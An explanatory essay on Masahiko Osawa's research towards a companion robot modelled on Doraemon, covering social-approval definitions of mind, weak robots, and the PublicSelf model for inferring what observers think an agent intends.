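# Masahiko Osawa's research on human-agent interaction and the Doraemon project

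## Who is Masahiko Osawa, and why does he study interaction?

Masahiko Osawa (大澤正彦) is a Japanese computer scientist and an associate professor at Nihon University in Tokyo. He wants to build a real version of Doraemon, the robot cat in a manga that Fujiko F. Fujio began in 1969. Doraemon comes from the twenty-second century to live with Nobita, a boy who fails at nearly everything. When something goes wrong, Nobita runs to him in tears and Doraemon brings out a gadget to fix it. In tourism.jp's *We Ask AI Researcher Mr. Masahiko Osawa What Travel Will Look Like*, Osawa remarks that the results are often poor, and he is impressed that the story carries on anyway.

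The project focuses more on Doraemon as a companion than on his gadgets. In a 2026 Keio University interview, *Building a Truly Caring Doraemon Through Japan's World-Leading HAI Technology*, Osawa suggests that what people perceive as Doraemon's intelligence may depend on his having a "heart", and that a heart is still hard to produce with conventional deep learning alone. He studies human-agent interaction to find what is missing.

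An agent, in this field, is an artefact that people treat as a social being and not as a tool. Osawa (2025), in *人と相互適応するエージェントの研究* ("Research on agents that adapt mutually with people"), counts robots, computer-graphics characters and chatbots as agents. Human-agent interaction, or HAI, studies and designs the dealings between people and such agents, and takes both as one system. Nobita and Doraemon are Osawa's usual example of such a system. The approach has a practical attraction too: if the person helps, the robot needs less technology of its own. (Hirotaka Osawa of Keio University, who contrasts agents with tools in *Human-Agent Interaction and Imagination Expanding Society* (2025), is a different researcher in the same field, and many search results for "Osawa" and "HAI" are his.)

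People readily treat machines this way. Michita Imai, the Keio professor who later supervised Masahiko Osawa, led a project on this from 2014 to 2019, listed in the Japanese grants database KAKEN as *Research on ambient intelligence systems to support human-machine mutual-adaptation*. It started from the premise that people who watch a machine act on its own tend to assume it has a mind, even though machines run on programs and have no feelings. Imai's group wanted machines to behave in line with that assumption, or else to lead people to a more useful one.

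People apply to machines an ability they use on each other. Psychologists call it theory of mind, and it consists of attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predicting their behaviour from them. If someone moves a woman's keys from the hall to the kitchen while she is out, anyone with a theory of mind can predict that she will look in the hall, because she believes the keys are still there. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model puts this reasoning into a form that a programmer can use. In the model, beliefs and desires together produce an intention. The woman wants her keys and believes they are in the hall, so she intends to go there. A program can apply the model forwards, to choose an agent's next action, or backwards, to work out which beliefs and desires would explain an action it has observed.

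### Three ways to predict a smartphone

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances people take when predicting what a thing will do. Osawa considers the distinction important for HAI, and he used a smartphone as an example when explaining it to the magazine *Ad Studies* for *心を感じるロボットをみんなでつくる* ("Building robots with a mind you can feel, together", 2023).

If you let go of a phone, you expect it to fall. You are taking the physical stance, which means predicting from physical law. You could also use physics to predict what happens when you swipe the screen, but you would have to think about capacitive sensing and the movement of electrons in a semiconductor, and nobody does. Instead you take the design stance and predict from a rule you have learned, such as that swiping a certain way brings up the next screen. When the phone rings and you hear a greeting, you answer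 it without thinking about how your voice turns into a signal or how the software handles the call. You follow the conversation by considering what the other person means and wants. This is the intentional stance, Dennett's name for predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and aims.

For Osawa, feeling that something has a mind means being able to predict and interpret it through the intentional stance.

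The phone call is a slightly imperfect illustration of that, because the mind on the line is the caller's. It shows how easily people change stance while holding the same object, but not that they will take the intentional stance towards the object itself, which a real Doraemon would require. Another of Osawa's comparisons comes closer. People hesitate when presented with a new AI technology but not with a new employee, although they have met neither before. They assume that the newcomer's mind works roughly as other minds do. They can't check, because minds are invisible, but if people had to understand each other's minds fully before interacting, they couldn't even say good morning. Social life therefore depends on people acting as if they understood each other.

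Osawa wants technology that people can deal with as they would with a new colleague. He gives the example of grandparents who can't understand how to use a smartphone until a grandchild offers to practise with them. He would like the machine to provide that help itself.

### The talk that changed his subject

Osawa at first thought of intelligence as something one creates by programming. In 2014, as a fourth-year undergraduate at Keio, he joined a laboratory that worked on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He told *Ad Studies* that he had looked down on the HAI laboratory because its members made toy-like robots and played with them, which he did not consider intelligence.

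Then he went to an AI symposium on campus. The speakers included Hiroshi Ishiguro, the Osaka University roboticist, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, who directed an AI laboratory at the company Dwango, but Imai's talk on interaction and intelligence made Osawa suspect he had been looking in the wrong place. In *Ad Studies*, he dates the symposium to about the start of his master's course, but in the Japanese original of the Keio interview, *Juku*'s *日本が世界に誇る「HAI」のテクノロジーで人に寄り添う「ドラえもんを本気でつくる」* (2026), he dates it to his undergraduate years. He worked under Imai from the second year of his master's until the end of his doctorate.

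The argument he took away starts from the premise that intelligence exists only together with an environment. For example, he says that an unprotected human in space or the deep sea cannot stay alive, and so stops being an intelligent system. Osawa grants that a Japanese speaker who goes abroad knowing no English still counts as an intelligent system, but has trouble communicating with anyone. He concludes that a thing is not intelligence where it does not function as an intelligent system. He is abandoning the view that the program is the intelligence, which implies that intelligence should stay the same in space or at the bottom of the sea because the program does.

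The natural objection is that a capacity can persist where nobody can use it. Our traveller speaks as fluently as ever on returning to Tokyo, without having relearned a word, so they must have kept the capacity while abroad. In the space example, the person loses their intelligence only because they die. An astronaut in a suit thinks perfectly well, surrounded by the same vacuum. The example shows that human intelligence needs a living human, which few people would deny, but it gives no reason to think that a program, which needs no air, would lose any intelligence in orbit.

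Part of the argument still holds. Saying that the traveller can speak Japanese means saying what would happen among people who understand it, and it is hard to see how one could describe the ability without mentioning those people. The environment need not be present, but the description has to include it. This supports a weaker claim than Osawa's, that nobody can say what intelligence a machine has without saying where and with whom it would show. The weaker claim is probably enough for someone who builds companions, since a robot that performs well alone on a bench may be useless to Nobita.

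Osawa's last step is closer to a choice than to a deduction. After stating the rival view, he answers that his group wants to build the kind of intelligence whose essence is interaction. That goal needs no proof, but he would need more than the two cases to show that interaction is the essence of intelligence in general.

The traveller can pick up some of the language, and the hosts can slow down and point at things. Osawa calls this adjustment on both sides mutual adaptation, and he says his current research aims to develop a method for bringing it about more reliably between people and agents.

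### A rodent brain and a doctorate

His doctoral thesis at Keio, *汎用人工知能実現に向けた人とエージェントの相互適応の研究* (2020), has the English title "Mutual adaptation of human and agents towards artificial general intelligence". In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AGI* (2017), Yamakawa explains that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can solve many kinds of problem, including ones its designers did not anticipate. Yamakawa was a leading advocate of the Whole Brain Architecture approach, an engineering programme that uses the brain as a guide to building human-like AGI. Osawa attended the study group that Yamakawa ran with Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, and in the summer of 2014 he founded a separate group for its younger members. His group attracted AI researchers, neuroscientists, psychologists and designers, and had about 2,600 members by 2025.

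Osawa took this brain-inspired approach in the research project he carried out on a fellowship during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2020. *Development of RBM-Based Cognitive Architecture Focused on the Hippocampus* describes a cognitive architecture, an overall plan of how the parts of a mind fit together, modeled on mice and rats. It centers on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is essential to memory. The "RBM" in the title is the restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns which patterns are probable in its data. It has one layer of input units and one hidden layer, with connections only between the layers. Osawa drew on neuroscience, engineering and cognitive science to develop the architecture, and he planned to use it in robots that interact with people.

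One robot from this period combined Osawa's interest in a machine's internal workings with his interest in its interaction with people. *半自律テレプレゼンスロボットの不快刺激の学習と回避行動の表出* ("Learning of Unpleasant Stimuli and Expressing Avoiding Behavior of Semi-Autonomous Telepresence Robot") describes a hand-held robot that Osawa and Imai built to let a distant operator see, hear and act through it. It used a head-mounted display for the operator and binaural microphones, which reproduce sound as two ears would hear it. Their usability survey suggested that the microphones made the operator feel more present but also delivered more unpleasant noise. They therefore added a network that learns to detect sounds the operator would dislike, and an accumulator model that determines when the robot should shy away on its own. The movement spares the operator some of the noise. It also shows the person holding the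 robot that something is unpleasant, which a purely internal fix, such as a microphone filter, would not do.

By the end of the fellowship, Osawa's emphasis had moved far from rodents. In the final summary, KAKEN's *海馬に着目したRBMベース認知アーキテクチャの開発*, he names a new way to define AGI as the most important result. He proposed a definition by social approval, under which something is an AGI if the people who interact with it accept it as one, whereas other researchers tended to list the functions an AGI must have. He identified mutual adaptation as an especially important means to that acceptance. Under this definition, a likeness to the brain, including the hippocampus, is at most one way to gain acceptance, and a machine without that likeness would also count if people accepted it. The fellowship also produced work on how an agent might infer its partner's view of it, including the PublicSelf model,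 which an agent uses to infer what intention an observer attributes to it.

### Nihon University and the year 2044

Osawa moved to Nihon University as an assistant professor in April 2020 and rose to associate professor in 2023. In December 2020 he also took charge of a new research centre there, the Research Institute for the Next-Generation Society, or RINGS. RINGS also supports work beyond Doraemon. Osawa runs it on the motto that it takes a hundred people to achieve a hundred people's dreams, and students from every discipline in the faculty take part. One student with low vision built a white cane that gives directions by vibration alone, so that he could listen to music while he walked.

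One team in Osawa's laboratory used to build robots that people feel have a mind, another wrote programs to infer what people are thinking, and a third helped put the results into use. By 2023 he wanted to put more effort into combining the robots with these programs.

All this is part of a thirty-year plan that he drew up in 2014. He counts the doctorate, the research centre, the community of supporters, a definition of Doraemon and a prototype robot as results of the plan's first part. By 2029, the halfway point, he wants to be in a position to concentrate on Doraemon. He insists that 2044 marks the end of the project, not the completion of a perfect Doraemon, because each person has their own image of what Doraemon should be. This is consistent with his definition by social approval, but it also makes the plan hard to fail, since the project can end on time regardless of what it has built.

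### Why he came round to language models

For years Osawa deliberately kept natural language out of his robots. He explains in *Juku* that if a Doraemon used words superficially, the essential part of intelligence would become harder to see. His publications from his doctoral years fit this account, including a 2017 study, listed at KAKEN, of a robot that could not speak words playing shiritori, the Japanese game in which each word must begin with the last sound of the one before.

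Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its successors, changed Osawa's mind. They learn from vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. Osawa came to feel that they capture something essential about intelligence, and he began to use them. He now wants a Doraemon that connects with people through both heart and language.

He presents this as an impression the technology made on him, and it does not remove his earlier worry, because a machine's fluent talk makes it harder to tell whether it understands the other person at all. The change is also in slight tension with the argument from environment, because a language model acquires much of its ability from stored text, with no partner present. One could answer that this text is largely a record of people dealing with one another.

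Osawa reports two ways of combining a language model with a cognitive model of the other person, the part of an agent that represents what its partner believes, wants and intends. In LEC the language model works inside the cognitive model, and in CEL the cognitive model goes into the language model's prompt. Both are meant to help the agent understand what a speaker implies beyond the literal words, which he regarded as a weak point of language models.

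## When does a robot count as having a mind?

Osawa told *Ad Studies* that there are two ways to define something one wants to build. One is to list functional requirements, in which case a robot would count as Doraemon once it could do everything on the list. The other is social approval, in which case it would count as Doraemon if everyone thought it was. A list works well enough for a kettle, which has to hold water and boil it, but Osawa chose social approval for Doraemon.

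He explains the choice with a Twitter poll in which he asked whether Doraemon's head should be hard or soft. About 60% said hard and 40% said soft. If he had gone with the majority, he would have built a Doraemon that was wrong for everyone else. A list of requirements would raise the same problem for item after item, because people imagine the character differently. So he adopted the rule that whatever everyone accepts as Doraemon is Doraemon, and he tries to build something that people will more readily accept.

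Osawa's worry about acceptance came before the rule. As a new student at Keio, he went to karaoke with other first-years, who got excited about songs he had never heard. Doraemon fits in with everyone and everyone loves him, and Osawa began to doubt that people would accept a Doraemon from someone whose values were so different from theirs. He banned himself from technology outside his required classes. Until the end of his third year, he spent his time on student clubs, volunteering and a job in a department store.

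The poll is also a problem for social approval, because it is unclear how people who disagree about the head would all accept one robot. Still, people can accept a robot without agreeing on every feature. Readers of a novel picture the hero differently, yet most accept the actor in the film. Someone who voted for a soft head might likewise accept a Doraemon with a hard one after living with it for a few weeks. This is probably the best argument for preferring social approval to a list, although nobody can test it until there is a robot to live with.

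Some people will still refuse to accept the robot as Doraemon, so Osawa promises only a finished project for 2044. That leaves open how many people have to agree, and which ones. When he applied the rule to AGI, he let the people who interact with the machine decide. If the same goes for Doraemon, one robot could be Doraemon to the family that lives with it and an appliance to the neighbours. Whether a robot is Doraemon would then depend on whom you ask, as it does with whether someone is a friend but not with whether an animal is a cat.

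### Friends and minds

Osawa's next example is friendship. People are friends because they think they are, and nobody decides who their friends are by checking whether they message each other once a week and help each other when in trouble.

He then extends the rule to mind. When asked where the mind is, most people point to the head or the chest, as his three-year-old daughter did. Yet there is no organ called the mind, and nobody claims to have found a region of the brain that is the mind. People are still sure that they and others have minds. Osawa concludes that they have settled the matter by social approval, and that if everyone accepts that a robot has a mind, it may be right to count it as having one.

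The friendship example only partly works. Suppose Aya thinks Ken is her friend, but Ken puts up with her because her father might give him a job. When Aya finds out, she will say that she was wrong about Ken, not that he has just stopped being her friend. Thinking that someone is a friend isn't enough, because the other person has to think so too.

Social approval is less likely to settle whether something has a mind. A few surgical patients wake up under anaesthesia while a muscle relaxant keeps them from moving, and everyone else in the operating theatre wrongly believes they are unconscious. These patients are part of society too, and they disagree, but their disagreement settles the matter only because they really are awake. So a mind can exist without anyone else's approval, and it would be surprising if approval were enough to create one.

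Osawa partly answers this question by choosing a different goal. He knew of existing research on the mind from several disciplines, and after thinking it over, his group decided to aim for a robot whose mind can connect with a person's, rather than a robot that has a mind. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether people feel such a connection, but nobody knows how to test for a mind inside a machine. Osawa calls the whole approach provisional and the best he can manage for now.

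He doesn't always keep to the more modest aim. In the same interview he describes his work as finding out what a robot with a mind really is. In *Juku* he speaks of making people sense a heart in the robot, which fits the modest aim, but also of producing a heart, which sounds more ambitious. Engineers can still aim for social approval despite the case of the patient, but that case rules it out as an account of what minds are.

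### Step one: a rubbish bin that can't pick up rubbish

Osawa divides the work into three steps. In the first, people sense a mind in the robot. In the second, the robot copies the process people use and senses a mind in them. In the third, it applies the same process to its own behaviour.

His example of the first step is a robot by Michio Okada of Toyohashi University of Technology. Okada (2022) describes it in *"弱いロボット"だからできること* ("What only 'weak robots' can do") as a moving rubbish bin without arms or hands. An arm that could pick up litter would have needed machinery on the scale of a mineral collector for Mars, so Okada's group decided to rely on children to pick it up. They put the bin in an open space where children were playing, and it tottered about near them. The children wondered what it was and whether it was looking for rubbish, and they eventually put rubbish in it. When someone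 does this, the bin gives a small bow.

Okada came across the principle by accident. He and his colleagues were close to amateurs in robotics, and when they showed their clumsy robots to children, the children lost patience and began looking after the robots. He now designs by subtraction, leaving gaps in what a robot can do for people to fill. Another of his robots offers tissues to passers-by, mistimes the offer and draws back its hand. He writes that people see it as wanting to hand out tissues, and so take the intentional stance towards it.

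It makes sense that failure has this effect. If a bin sucked up litter without trouble, people would predict its behavior by rule, as they do with a vacuum cleaner. When it hovers beside a can and fails to collect it, people can most easily make sense of its behavior by supposing that it wants the can.

Okada can't tell how far the children act for the robot's sake, and he allows that they may simply be playing with a novelty. A child who puts rubbish in the bin may think the bin wants it, or may just like making the bin bow. Osawa cites the bin as a robot in which people feel a mind, but the children's help alone doesn't establish that.

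Working outside Osawa's group, Kawai, Fuse and colleagues (2026) studied whether people would see *enryo*, Japanese for holding back out of consideration for others, in a computer agent. In the experiment, reported in *Enryo as Considerate Action-Refraining*, two people and the agent each steered a basket in a virtual space and tried to catch 15 falling apples. The team gained 100 points for each catch and lost 100 for each missed apple or collision between baskets. One version of the agent went straight for every apple. The other checked at every time step whether a human player was closer to the landing point. If so, it stopped advancing and moved back and forth in small steps until it was the closest.

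Twenty university students played with both versions. The researchers hid the purpose of the study and mixed in an unrelated block-breaking game to make it harder to guess. The students rated the agent that held back as more considerate, more human-like and more likeable. Another 173 people, all native Japanese speakers, each watched a video of one version online. They also rated the agent that held back as more considerate and more likeable, but their ratings of how human-like the two agents were did not differ significantly.

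Kawai and colleagues suggest that the players found the agent more human-like because they had felt it respond to their own movements. This explanation would fit Osawa's view that interaction is essential. However, the players had met both versions, while each viewer saw only one, so the result might come from comparing the versions rather than from taking part. The researchers also doubt that people unfamiliar with *enryo* would find a basket that stops short of an apple as human-like.

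The experiment clearly illustrates the objection that approval may show only that people were persuaded. The players thought the agent was being considerate, when it was comparing distances. Their impression was partly right, since the agent really did leave apples to whoever was closer, and anyone who expected considerate behaviour would have predicted it correctly. But people normally expect more of a considerate partner, such as slowing down for a player who is struggling with the controller, and nothing in this agent's rule would make it do that. People's approval can therefore be accurate about what they have seen and still mislead them about what the agent will do next.

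### Steps two and three: turning the process round

For the second step, Osawa wants to analyse what information processing leads people to sense a mind, and then write a program that does the same when it observes a person. The person and the robot would then each credit the other with a mind, which was missing between Aya and Ken.

One difficulty is that people readily see minds where there are none. Kawai and colleagues point to a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people saw simple geometric shapes as living beings because of how they moved. A robot that faithfully copied the human process would make the same mistake. This does little harm as long as the robot observes only people, who do have minds. But it must still work out what a person believes and wants, which is much harder than detecting that someone is there.

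The third step is more open to challenge. Until then, Osawa says, people sense their own minds but the robot has no way of telling whether it has one. He suggests that a robot might recognise a mind of its own if its program observed its own behaviour. He stresses that nobody writes a program called "mind" at any stage. The PublicSelf model covers part of this step, since it lets an agent consider how its actions look to an observer.

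The third step, in which the robot observes its own behaviour, can't serve as a check on the first two. In step one, engineers shape the robot's behaviour so that people will sense a mind in it. In step two, they copy into the robot the process that makes people do so. If both steps succeed, the robot will find a mind when it observes itself, whether or not it has an inner life. Learning about one's own mind from one's own behaviour does have a precedent in psychology, since Daryl Bem argued that people partly work out their attitudes by noticing what they do. The third step might also still be useful, for example to a robot that needs to explain itself or notice that it looks angry.

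### Mini-Dora

Osawa's own candidate for step one is Mini-Dora, a character from the *Doraemon* anime that is much smaller than Doraemon. In *Anthropomorphic Character as a Milestone of Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Osawa, Kawasaki and colleagues (2017) proposed it as a milestone on the way to AGI. Mini-Dora can't speak a natural language, but the researchers assume that it shares people's mental model. It also needs human help, which makes it easier to build and, in their view, gives the research social value. They related several of its cognitive abilities to existing research, mainly in HAI and pattern recognition.

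In a companion paper on the robot's body, *Design and Development of Communication Robots Inspired by Personificated Characters*, Kawasaki, Osawa and colleagues (2017) argue that a small robot is enough for this milestone if it can express itself without words. Their robot does this by moving its arms, changing its facial expression and moving around. According to *Ad Studies*, Osawa's 2020 book, *ドラえもんを本気でつくる* ("Building Doraemon for Real"), recounts the trial and error that led to the making of Mini-Dora in the laboratory.

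None of these accounts reports a measured result. The abstracts of the two papers present a proposal and a hardware design but mention no trial with people, and in *Ad Studies* Osawa counts the prototype as finished without saying who has accepted it, or as what. This gap is odd because one attraction of defining Doraemon by approval is that the test is easy to describe. It consists of showing people the robot and asking them whether they accept it.

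Research on other minimal robots gives some reason to think that leaving things out can work. For *社会的受容性を志向するロブジェクト概念の提案とその教育分野への応用* ("Proposal of the Robject Concept Oriented Toward Social Acceptability and Its Educational Applications"), Nen Honjo (2026) built household objects with a hint of social behaviour, including a lamp, a microphone and a mist-maker. Using interviews and questionnaires, Honjo found that objects that still looked like objects but showed slight directedness could make people feel safe and mildly connected to them. People's expectations of robots strongly affected whether they accepted them.

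Expectations matter because of the adaptation gap, the difference between what people expect of an agent and what it turns out to do. A robot with a human face and fluent speech raises expectations that it will probably fail to meet, while a lamp that leans towards someone raises hardly any. This would favour a Mini-Dora that can't talk over one that talks badly. Honjo's work is independent of Osawa but not of Okada, who co-wrote several of the papers behind the thesis. Honjo was testing whether people would accept a lamp in the room, which is easier than accepting that the lamp has a mind.

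### A robot that shies away

Osawa and Imai's telepresence robot learns which noises its remote operator dislikes and shies away from them. KAKEN lists their 2019 article on the robot in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. The article's title specifies online learning, which means that the robot keeps adjusting as new data arrive.

Nobody feels the gratitude suggested by the bow of Okada's bin. When the telepresence robot flinches at a noise, however, its remote operator would dislike that noise too, provided that the network has learned correctly. Someone holding the robot who thinks "he hates that sound" is then right about the operator, though not about the machine. A design like this can partly answer the objection about persuasion, because the feeling that people read into the movement belongs to a person. But the survey findings concern the operator's experience, and don't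 show how the person holding the robot interprets the flinch.

### What happens when someone switches it off

Switching off a robot is delicate once people have accepted it as a companion. In a study presented at the Japanese Cognitive Science Society's conference in October 2024, Osawa, Kimura, Fukuda and Omori pointed out that a stopped robot may make a bad impression on people. They considered a design in which the agent's "soul" leaves the robot before it stops, so that people see only an empty body lying still. Osawa's summary of the study presents both the problem and the remedy as possibilities, and gives no ratings or number of participants.

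The apple-catching study offers a little indirect support. Kawai and colleagues had their agent move back and forth because they thought people might mistake a plain stop for a malfunction. They didn't test a plain stop, so their reasoning is also a designer's hunch.

A separate project at Keio had already used the idea of a movable soul. *Astral Projector* (Kondo, 2017) describes owners who won't send a robot for repair because its body would change, even if its software stayed the same. Owners can also suffer shock when a robot breaks for good. Kondo attributes this to people's feeling that the robot is alive. In living things the soul and the body can't separate, so people balk at a creature that could move into a new body. Kondo's remedy was a system that moves the soul from one robot to another. If this diagnosis is right, the 2024 design asks people to accept the separation they find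 difficult. Watching the soul leave might help them get used to it, or it might make the switched-off robot look even more like a corpse.

Kondo's owners also show how someone could exploit attachment. A person who can't bear to part with a robot's body would probably pay a monthly fee to keep its soul running, which in practice would be data on a company's server. Honjo found that the microphone, which did little more than seem to listen, encouraged people to disclose things about themselves. Defining success by approval gives a manufacturer no reason to avoid any of this, because whatever deepens the attachment also makes people more willing to say that the robot has a mind.

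Osawa does not answer this objection in *Ad Studies* or the Keio interview. He says that he wants technology to serve everyone and hopes people will find happiness in building Doraemon together, but other people can use the same methods with other aims. Okada's approach offers some protection, because a robot that openly fails is unlikely to make people overestimate its abilities. People may still overestimate its feelings, though, and the bow makes this more likely.

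One way to separate acceptance from deception would be to show people how the robot works and see whether they still accept it. Honjo's work with primary school pupils comes close to this. The children shared their classroom with a toy-box robot and wrote some of the program that controlled it. They became attached to it, took care of it and imagined what it might find difficult, while using trial and error to find out how it worked. Honjo was studying learning and did not ask whether the children thought the robot had a mind, but they cared about it even though they knew it ran on a program.

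## Can an agent work out what people think it intends?

A robot has an apple, and its colleague has an apple and a pear. The robot moves towards the back of the room, and the colleague says, "Hey, you can get this." A person in the robot's place would take "this" to mean the pear. The colleague has watched the robot go off without showing any interest in apples, concluded that it wants a pear, and offered to help.

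The scene comes from *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (2018). Yosuke Fukuchi of Keio led the work, with Osawa, Michita Imai, Hiroshi Yamakawa and Tatsuji Takahashi as co-authors. The robot can't tell which fruit the colleague means from his words alone. Checking its own goal doesn't help either, because he is talking about the goal he thinks it has. To understand him, the robot has to estimate what he thinks that goal is.

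Older programs could avoid this problem. Sonja, which David Chapman described in 1991, could respond to "No, the other one" by switching targets. It had an explicit target, and its design assumed that the speaker knew what that was. An agent that learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) has no explicit target. Its aims are spread through the parameters of a neural network, and a person watching can only guess at them from its movements.

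### Four intentions

Fukuchi and colleagues distinguish four intentions that are easy to confuse. For example, suppose the robot was actually going to a charging point.

| Intention | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot is actually doing | ι* | Going to charge |
| The robot's estimate of its own intention | ι⁰ | Going to charge, if it judges itself correctly |
| The colleague's estimate of the robot's intention | ι¹ | Getting a pear |
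| The robot's estimate of the colleague's estimate | ι² | Getting a pear, if it judges him correctly |

The robot needs ι² to understand the offer, and it needs to compare ι² with ι⁰ to decide how to respond. Here the two differ, so the colleague has misread the robot's intention and the robot can ignore the pear. This assumes that the colleague wants to help. If the robot thought he wanted to obstruct it, it would have to interpret the same words as an attempt to keep it from the pear.

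Psychologists distinguish private self-awareness (attention to one's own thoughts and feelings) from public self-awareness (attention to how one appears to others). The PublicSelf model is named after public self-awareness and estimates only ι². An agent would need another method to estimate ι⁰, so it can't decide whether to accept the pear using the model alone.

### How the PublicSelf model works

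Earlier Bayesian models of theory of mind describe an observer who watches an agent and updates probabilities about its mental state. PublicSelf puts a model of that observer inside the agent.

The agent knows only what its own camera shows and which actions it has taken. It doesn't know the full layout of the room, what the observer sees, or what the observer thinks the agent has seen. It also doesn't know what belief, desire and intention the observer attributes to it.

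The agent begins with the layouts that fit its own view. For each one it works out what the observer could see from his position, and from that what he would suppose the agent has seen. This gives the belief he would attribute to the agent, such as "it knows there is a pear on the left". The agent then considers how likely its latest action would be if it had that belief and wanted an apple, and how likely if it wanted a pear. In reduced form, the update is:

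P(i | a, b) ∝ P(a | b, i) × P(i)

Here *i* is the attributed intention, *a* is the action and *b* is the attributed belief. P(i) is the probability of the intention before the action, and ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The full equation also sums over what the agent can't observe.

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the model adds. An observer sees an agent move towards an apple. Before the move, he gave a probability of 0.5 each to the agent wanting the apple and wanting a pear. The probability of this move is 0.6 if the agent wants the apple and 0.2 if it wants the pear. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.30 and 0.10, so the probability that it wants the apple rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A second move with the same likelihoods would raise it to 0.9.

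Now suppose that the observer can't see what the agent is approaching, and that an apple and a pear are equally likely to be there. Averaged over the two possibilities, either kind of agent would make the move with probability 0.4, so his estimate stays at 0.5. The agent can see the apple, but it should conclude that the observer can't tell what it wants.

Fukuchi and colleagues built a much simpler version of the model for a simulated field with two apples, two pears and one agent. The observer had a fixed viewpoint and could see only the centre of the field, and the agent knew which area the observer could see. The only possible desires were for an apple or a pear, and each led directly to the matching intention. To keep the number of layouts finite, the researchers divided the field into a 7-by-25 grid, which still allows 226,517,550 arrangements of the fruit.

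They also simplified the attributed belief. The program starts by treating every arrangement as equally likely, then rejects those that contradict something both the agent and the observer could see. It can't learn anything from what the agent does out of sight. If the agent passes an apple, disappears to the right and comes back, a person can infer that there are no pears over there, but the program can't.

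### Comparing the model with people

The experiment used six episodes. In the two simple ones, the agent soon saw its target and went straight to it. In the two misleading ones, it headed for one kind of fruit, then ignored it and went elsewhere. In the two blind ones, it headed for something outside the observer's view.

Eleven students watched the episodes frame by frame from the observer's viewpoint and moved a slider at every frame to show how likely they thought each intention was. The researchers excluded two students who had assumed that an agent that started in front of an apple probably wanted one, even though the instructions had said that the starting positions were random. Excluding them makes sense for a test of how people interpret movement, but a robot in a kitchen would encounter people who make the same assumption.

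The model's estimates correlated strongly with the remaining students' judgements in the simple episodes (r = 0.90) and much less in the misleading ones (r = 0.46). A straight-line relationship accounts for about 81% of the variation in the simple episodes and 21% in the misleading ones (the squares of the correlations).

In the blind episodes, the model gave even odds throughout. Most of the students had no more information than the model, but in one episode three of them leaned towards the pear. One explained that he could already see an apple in the middle of the field, so the fruit out of sight was more likely to be a pear. His reasoning was good, although the agent was after the other apple. Fukuchi and colleagues considered it impossible for the agent to anticipate this reasoning, because it had never seen the apple in the middle. That seems a little too strong. The agent had seen both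 pears and one apple, and its model assumed two of each, so it could have allowed for the chance that the observer was looking at the apple it hadn't seen.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the weaker match in the misleading episodes. One is that people changed their minds about what the agent knew. When it turned away from a pear, some students gasped and said it seemed not to have noticed the pear or to have lost sight of it. The program couldn't revise the attributed belief in this way.

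Alternatively, people may have stopped believing that the agent wanted either fruit. It often stood still, or turned one way and then the other, and some students reported feeling anxious and finding it hard to choose. They may have answered near fifty-fifty because they had lost confidence, and the model doesn't allow for an agent without a goal. This matters for Osawa's project, which depends on people taking the intentional stance towards a robot. Okada's rubbish bin also hesitates, but always around rubbish, which may help people see what it wants.

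With nine people and two episodes of each kind, the experiment can show that the model can match human judgement in easy cases, but not how reliably. The correlations use every answer at every frame, which produces many data points from very few people and clips, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The researchers didn't test a cruder rule, such as "it wants whatever it is moving towards", which might have done almost as well in a simple episode.

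The result for the misleading episodes is more worrying, because an agent most needs the model when people misread its intentions. No one in the experiment talked to the agent, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would help a robot understand "you can get this".

### Explaining the next move

An agent that can tell when people misread it could try to correct them by explaining itself or moving differently. The Keio group had already worked on explanation in *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017), which Osawa co-wrote. The agent in that paper reused its teacher's instructions to describe what it was about to do.

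Suppose a teacher says "go left" while an agent is learning. Nobody tells the agent what "left" means, and early on it often does something else. The method assumes that the agent is more likely to have followed the instructions in the attempts that earned the most reward. It sorts the movements in those attempts into groups and finds the average instruction for each group. To explain itself later, the agent simulates its next 60 steps, matches the resulting movement to a group, and gives that group's instruction.

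The researchers tried this on a modified version of *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a rocket has to land gently on the moon. A simple rule, used in place of a human teacher, generated the instructions "fall to the left", "fall straight down" and "fall to the right". Nine male students then watched the start of 20 landings, with the ground flattened and the flags removed, and predicted where the rocket would come down. Five saw the explanations and four did not.

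The two groups differed significantly in only two of the 20 episodes. In one, the rocket fell in a straight line and then veered sharply right, and the explanation helped people expect this. In the other, the rocket drifted gently left, but the explanation stayed near the centre and misled people into expecting a straight fall. The method had learned finer distinctions for movements to the right than to the left. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 comparisons would produce about one significant difference by chance, so the study doesn't establish that the explanations helped overall.

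The misleading episode also shows that this approach does not account for what the viewer already thinks. The agent described its next move the same way regardless, and it could not detect that he had taken "roughly the middle" to mean "straight down".

### Moving so that people understand

People also reveal their intentions by how they move. Researchers call a robot's motion legible if it lets an observer work out the robot's goal early. For example, if an apple and a pear lie side by side, a robot reaching for the apple can swing out to the apple's side from the start.

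This can backfire when the observer sees less than the robot does. If he can see the apple but not the pear, a robot that swings wide to avoid suggesting the pear will look to him as if it is ignoring the apple. In *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* (2022), Fukuchi, Osawa and the same co-authors as in 2018 used PublicSelf to address this problem. Fukuchi wrote the software, ran the experiments and drafted the paper in consultation with Osawa.

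Their agent calculates how likely an observer would be to infer its intention correctly from each possible action. It replaces its ordinary action with a clearer one only if the gain is large enough to justify the change, judged by a threshold that the researchers set by hand. They compared the resulting motion with the agent's ordinary motion and with "FalseProjective" motion, in which the agent also tries to be clear but assumes that the observer knows everything it knows.

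In the first test, five neural networks stood in for observers and judged which fruit the agent wanted. The researchers trained them on 1,847 layouts in which all three kinds of motion were identical, then tested them on 695 in which the motions differed. PublicSelf motion scored significantly higher than ordinary motion from the fourth time step to the twelfth, and higher than FalseProjective motion from the sixth to the tenth. The advantage over FalseProjective motion was small, with an effect size of at most 0.17. It was significant only when the observer lacked information that the agent had, as one would expect if the model works for the intended reason.

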